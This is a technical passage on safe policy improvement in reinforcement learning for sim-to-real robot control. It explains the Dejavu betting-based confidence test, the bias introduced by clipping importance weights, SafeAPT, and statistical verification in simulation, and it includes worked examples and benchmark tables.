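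HCPI needs a lot of data. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) found that an earlier bound of this kind was almost vacuous even with 2,000 episodes. According to *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), a tight bound can take as many as ten million. An alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the records many times to see how much the estimate varies. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that it reduces the data needed about tenfold, but its bounds are only approximate, so the true error probability may be higher than $\delta$.

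The second limit is that the risk of error grows with repeated tests. If each test has an error probability of $\delta$, the chance of at least one error in $k$ tests can be as high as $k\delta$. The original paper gave this bound as $2\delta$ for any number of tests, and Thomas (2017) corrected it to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound reaches 1 after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything. An operator who improves a policy every week would reach that point within five months.

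### A bet that the candidate is safe

Dejavu, the method by Tangri and Calliess, addresses both limits. It trains candidates in a simulator and tests each one on the baseline's runs in the target. For each run of $H$ steps, it computes the statistic

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\min(\rho_t,\rho_{\max})\,c_t.$$

The clip $\rho_{\max}$ keeps a single run from having an enormous weight. As a result, $X$ lies between 0 and a known maximum,

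$$X_{\max}=\rho_{\max}\,c_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a number of runs chosen in advance. If the operator keeps checking the bound as data arrive and stops at the first favourable result, the probability of error rises. Dejavu uses a betting confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the operator checks it.

Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets, run after run, that the average of $Y=X/X_{\max}$ is below some value $m$. After run $n$, the capital is

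$$K_n=K_{n-1}\,\big(1+b_n(m-Y_n)\big),$$

where the size of the bet, $b_n\ge0$, depends only on earlier runs. Cheap runs increase the capital and costly ones reduce it. If the true average is $m$ or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable. A theorem by Ville from 1939 then says that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. A gambler who gets that rich therefore has strong evidence that the average is below $m$. The largest $m$ for which the capital is still below $1/\alpha$, multiplied by $X_{\max}$, is an upper bound $U_n$ on the average of $X$.

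The operator promotes the candidate as soon as

$$U_n+\frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\le d.$$

The second term covers any cost after step $H$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$, it is 0.004 for 1,000 steps and 36.6 for 100 steps. One of the paper's tasks has 100-step episodes and a budget of 1.4, so the rule as written could never promote a candidate there. But those episodes end after 100 steps, so there is no later cost and the term can be set to zero.

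In the corridor, the candidate with edge probability 0.6 has a maximum weight of 1.5, so $X_{\max}=15$ and the budget of 0.6 corresponds to $m=0.04$. Dejavu limits the bets so that the gambler can lose at most half the capital in any run. With the largest allowed bet, a run without a slip multiplies the capital by 1.021, and an edge run with one slip multiplies it by 0.969. For $\alpha=0.05$, the capital has to reach 20, which takes at least 146 runs even if the robot never slips.

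### How much data a test needs

The number of runs depends mostly on the slack $s$, the distance between the average of $X$ and the budget (after subtracting the term for late costs). Tangri and Calliess prove that the average number of runs before promotion is at least

$$2\ln\frac1\alpha\;\max\left(\frac1\kappa\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big),\;\frac{\Gamma}{s}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $X$, and $\Gamma$ is the distance from the budget up to $X_{\max}$, again allowing for late costs. The factor $\kappa=(X_{\max}+\Gamma)/(2\Gamma)$ is close to 1 when the budget is small compared with $X_{\max}$. The table shows this formula's results for the corridor, with $\alpha=0.05$ and the clip set at each candidate's highest weight.

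| Candidate's probability of taking the edge | Expected cost | Slack | Average number of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 710 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 3,600 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 68,000 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0 | Infinite |

The last candidate is safe, but the test can't distinguish it from one that is slightly over the budget. The method therefore leaves part of the budget unused in practice.

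A long task makes the second term in the formula large. In the paper's cheetah task, the runs have 1,000 steps, the clip is $e\approx2.72$ and the budget is 5, so $X_{\max}$ is about 272. One test may add at most 1,024 runs. At the first test's error level of 0.019, a candidate needs a slack of about 2.1 for the formula to allow an average of that many runs, so its estimated cost would have to be below 3.

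Dejavu saves runs by refusing a candidate early if the capital is growing too slowly to reach its target in time. This may reject a good candidate, but it doesn't endanger anyone. Tangri and Calliess also considered subtracting a cost model's predictions from the statistic, a standard way to reduce variance. They rejected it because it would triple the width of the statistic's range and at least double $\Gamma$, and therefore the second term in the formula.

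### One error budget for unlimited tests

Suppose the operator accepts a probability of 0.075 that at least one test promotes an unsafe policy. If every test gets the same share of this error budget, the budget eventually runs out. The shares can instead shrink, with $1/2$ of the budget for the first test, $1/6$ for the second, $1/12$ for the third and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests are run, but the shares soon become very small.

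Dejavu improves on this by passing a successful test's share of the allowed probability of promoting an unsafe candidate on to the next baseline. If the promoted candidate is safe, that error didn't happen, and the next test can use the share again. If the candidate is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, so the proof needs to count only the first unsafe promotion.

After a refusal, the baseline stays the same, and the next test reuses the baseline's recorded runs. Dejavu fixes the error levels for all tests of one baseline before collecting any runs from it, because choosing a level after looking at the data would invalidate the bound. The table shows the resulting levels.

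| Test | Shrinking shares only | Dejavu, every candidate promoted | Dejavu, every candidate refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.75% | 1.88% | 1.88% |
| Second | 1.25% | 2.71% | 0.94% |
| Third | 0.63% | 3.18% | 0.31% |
| Fourth | 0.38% | 3.48% | 0.16% |

If promotions continue without a refusal, the level $\alpha$ approaches 4.8%. Refusals lower it quickly, but the number of runs required grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1.88% to 0.16% requires about 1.6 times as many runs, and the earlier runs count toward that total.

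Under the lifetime theorem, the probability of ever running an unsafe policy is at most $\alpha+\alpha_0$, where $\alpha$ is the total budget for the tests and $\alpha_0$ is the probability that the first baseline was unsafe. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.075 and $\alpha_0$ was 0.025, so the bound was 10%.

### What a poor simulator costs

The simulator only produces candidates. The test uses costs from the target data and weights computed from the two policies, so a simulator error can't make an unsafe candidate look safe. In the corridor, a simulator with $p=0.05$ produces a candidate that always takes the edge. Its cost in the target is 0.8, and the test rejects it with high probability.

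A poor simulator wastes data. If a candidate policy meets a training budget $d_{\text{sim}}$ in the simulator, its slack in the target is at least $d-d_{\text{sim}}$ minus both the simulation lemma's bound on the rise in cost and the allowance for late costs. The guaranteed slack is therefore smaller when the simulator is less accurate, and a policy with less slack needs more runs to pass the test or is refused.

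Even a perfect simulator is little help if the training budget equals the real one, because the best policy uses the whole budget and leaves no slack. Tangri and Calliess used equal budgets in their experiments, with simulators that underestimated the cost, so candidates that used their full simulated budget were unsafe in the target. The useful promotions had to come from candidates still below that budget. These existed because training started from a cautious baseline and penalised the KL divergence from it, so each candidate differed only a little from its predecessor. The penalty also keeps the weights close to 1, which reduces the variance.

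### Three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with other methods on the cheetah, hazard and frozen-lake tasks from their SPiDR tests, with 20 runs per method. The targets differed from the simulators as follows.

| Task | Budget | Change from simulator to target | Target steps Dejavu used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, mass up to 10% lower, damping up to 20% lower | 9.57 million |
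| Point robot | 8 | Motors 10–30% stronger, damping 10–35% lower, slightly different mass, commands one step late | 8.65 million |
| Frozen lake | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

Importance sampling remains valid despite the point robot's delayed commands, which would invalidate many other methods. The transition probabilities cancel even if they depend on the whole history, as long as the policies use only the recorded observations.

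Dejavu stayed within its 10% allowance on every task and earned more reward than the other two safe methods, SPiDR and HCPI. HCPI hardly improved on the initial policy, despite using about 9.9 million steps on each of the two robot tasks. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which learned directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often ran policies that exceeded the budget.

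The comparison with HCPI doesn't isolate the effect of the betting test. Each HCPI candidate came from one CPO step on 64 real episodes, while each Dejavu candidate trained for 4.1 million steps in a simulator. A better source of candidates could explain much of the difference in results. Twenty runs per task is also a small sample for checking a 10% limit, since 20 runs without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of 14%.

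The data requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because the baseline collects the runs during normal operation. Collecting 9.57 million steps takes about 53 hours at 50 decisions a second, but would take more than a thousand years at one decision an hour.

### When clipping hides the cost

The theorem assumes that no weight exceeds $\rho_{\max}$, so the clip never takes effect. Clipping a weight can only lower the estimated cost, which makes the candidate look safer.

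If the operator clips weights at 1.5 when evaluating the corridor candidate that always takes the edge, the weight of the edge runs falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the estimated cost becomes $0.4\times1.5\times0.8=0.48$. The candidate then appears to be within the budget of 0.6, although its true cost is 0.8, and more data would make the operator more confident in the wrong estimate.

The operator can detect the problem by averaging the clipped weights. Without clipping, the average would be 1. In this example it is $0.4\times1.5=0.6$, so 40% of the probability is missing. Tangri and Calliess call this average the retained mass. They report mean values of 0.80 for the cheetah, 0.92 for the point robot and 0.98 for the frozen lake. All three are below 1, so clipping took effect on every task, and the lifetime theorem does not strictly cover any of them.

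The effect depends on which runs lose weight. If the missing 20% on the cheetah were spread evenly across runs with typical costs, a policy with a true cost of 6 would be estimated at 4.8, just under the budget of 5. If the clipped runs were unusually costly, the error would be larger. Clipping affects runs that the candidate is much more likely to produce than the baseline, so a candidate that gains reward by taking more risks would be the most likely to benefit from the underestimate.

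Tangri and Calliess also prove an upper limit on the bias,

$$c_{\max}\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,(1-\bar\rho_t),$$

where $\bar\rho_t$ is the retained mass at step $t$. Adding this limit to the estimated cost would restore the guarantee, provided that the operator also allowed for sampling error in $\bar\rho_t$. But with a retained mass of 0.80 at every step, the limit is 20 on the cheetah, four times the whole budget, and no candidate could pass. Raising the clip reduces the bias but increases $X_{\max}$ and the number of runs needed.

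Dejavu multiplies the ratios before clipping, so ratios above and below 1 can cancel. Clipping each ratio first, as some other algorithms do, would be worse. If each ratio is capped at 1, the weights can't exceed 1 either, so the candidate's estimated cost is never higher than the baseline's own cost, and the test would miss the extra cost it is meant to detect.

In separate evaluation runs in the target environment, the policies that ran in the experiments were safe often enough. This suggests that the bias was tolerable on these tasks, but an operator who moves to a new task has to check the retained mass again.

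### Other conditions for the test

The first baseline must be safe. Dejavu can check this with the baseline's own runs, which need no reweighting, but the baseline has to run in the target environment before the check is complete. The earlier hardware tests of simulator-trained policies show that running the first baseline safely is itself a transfer problem.

The candidate must also be independent of the runs used to test it. If an operator trained 1,000 candidates, picked the one that looked best on the current records, and tested it on those same records, it might look good only by luck. This also means the operator can't use the current baseline's data to correct the simulator for the next candidate, but can use data from earlier baselines.

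Finally, the runs must be independent of each other and the target's dynamics must stay fixed. Suppose the corridor floor from the earlier example, with $p=0.12$ when wet and $p=0.04$ when dry, now stays wet or dry for a week at a time. Records from a dry week give an estimated cost of 0.4 for always taking the edge, and with enough runs that candidate would be promoted. In the next wet week its cost would be 1.2. The confidence bound is calculated as if thousands of runs were independent, although they all describe one week's floor. Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics and systems that run without resets to future work.

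### Choosing among simulated policies with a few real trials

Some robots have no safe baseline policy with thousands of recorded runs. In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) instead tested candidate policies in the target environment, but chose them so cautiously that few trials were unsafe.

SafeAPT first builds a collection of policies in simulation. For a robot arm that hits a hockey puck, it divides the table into small cells and, for each cell, looks for a policy that sends the puck there. It runs every policy in several simulators with different friction and measures safety in each, for example as the puck's distance from the table's edge. The policy's safety score is its worst (lowest) result. If two policies reach the same cell, SafeAPT keeps the one with the higher score.

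On the real robot, the algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the safety scores. This statistical model predicts a score and an error bar for every cell, and assumes that similar outcomes have similar scores. Its predictions start at the simulated scores and shift as real trials come in. A second Gaussian process does the same for reward. Before each trial, the algorithm excludes every policy whose predicted safety $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ fail the condition

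$$\mu-z\,\sigma\ge\text{safety limit},$$

then tries the policy with the highest expected improvement in reward. If the Gaussian process is accurate, a trial with $z=2$ breaks the limit with probability at most 2.3%. That applies to each trial. Over 20 independent trials at this maximum, the chance of at least one violation is 37%.

In one simulated task, a lander had to hover at 100 metres without dropping below 40, under unknown gravity. It hovered at around 200 metres in its first trial and lower in later trials. The table shows the average number of violations per experiment, with 20 trials in each simulated experiment and 15 in each real one.

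| Method | Lander | Arm among unsafe regions | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Without updating the safety model | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| Collection built in only one simulator | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation without a collection | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

The second row shows why safety scores from simulation aren't enough, even when each score is the worst from several simulators. In the real hockey task, SafeAPT had no safety violations in 120 trials across eight experiments and reached 97% of the maximum reward.

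SafeAPT needs far fewer real runs than Dejavu, but its guarantee depends on the Gaussian process rather than on recorded costs alone. If safety changes abruptly between neighbouring cells, the error bars can be too narrow. The method also suits tasks whose outcome can be described by one or two numbers, such as where a puck stops. The arm broke its limit in some experiments even in simulation, so SafeAPT is suitable only where an occasional violation is acceptable.

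### A certificate that covers the simulator

Developers can also test a policy statistically using only simulation. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained policies for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor. They then ran each policy in scenarios with random starting states and disturbances and checked whether it ever broke a limit on position, speed or angle. If a policy passes enough scenarios in a row, its probability of failure is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. When the number of scenarios is fixed, 459 are enough, because a policy with a 1% chance of failing each scenario would pass all 459 with a probability of just under 1%.

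If the policy fails a scenario, the algorithm adds that scenario to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the test. Once the policy passes, the algorithm enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process. Errors can accumulate, as they do in HCPI. If 20 successive policies each had a failure rate just above 1%, the chance that at least one of them passed would be about 18%.

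The cart's final region was 6 times as large as a mathematically certified one, and the quadrotor's was 224 times as large. Four policies trained with other reinforcement-learning methods and domain randomisation failed the test. Their failure rates in the smaller region were 2.6% to 13.7% on the cart and 5.3% to 47.6% on the quadrotor.

The certificate covers only scenarios drawn from the same simulator and distribution of disturbances. If the real motors are weaker than any simulated ones, the 1% figure does not apply to the real failure rate. Importance sampling on the baseline's records avoids this problem because those records come from the target.

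Curcio and colleagues therefore also tested the policies on a real cart and a real quadrotor, and both completed their tasks even in the wind of a large fan. The mathematically certified controller failed on the quadrotor in that wind. These tests measured tracking and completion time on only one machine of each type, so they don't give a failure rate either.

A policy that passes a test in one simulator can fail even in another simulator. The two quadrotor policies from the first training stage had passed the test for the small region, but neither completed a flight in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The flight may have left the small region, and the certificate doesn't apply outside it. Policies from the last stage completed the same flight. Curcio and colleagues suggest using the size of the verified region to judge whether a policy is ready for hardware.
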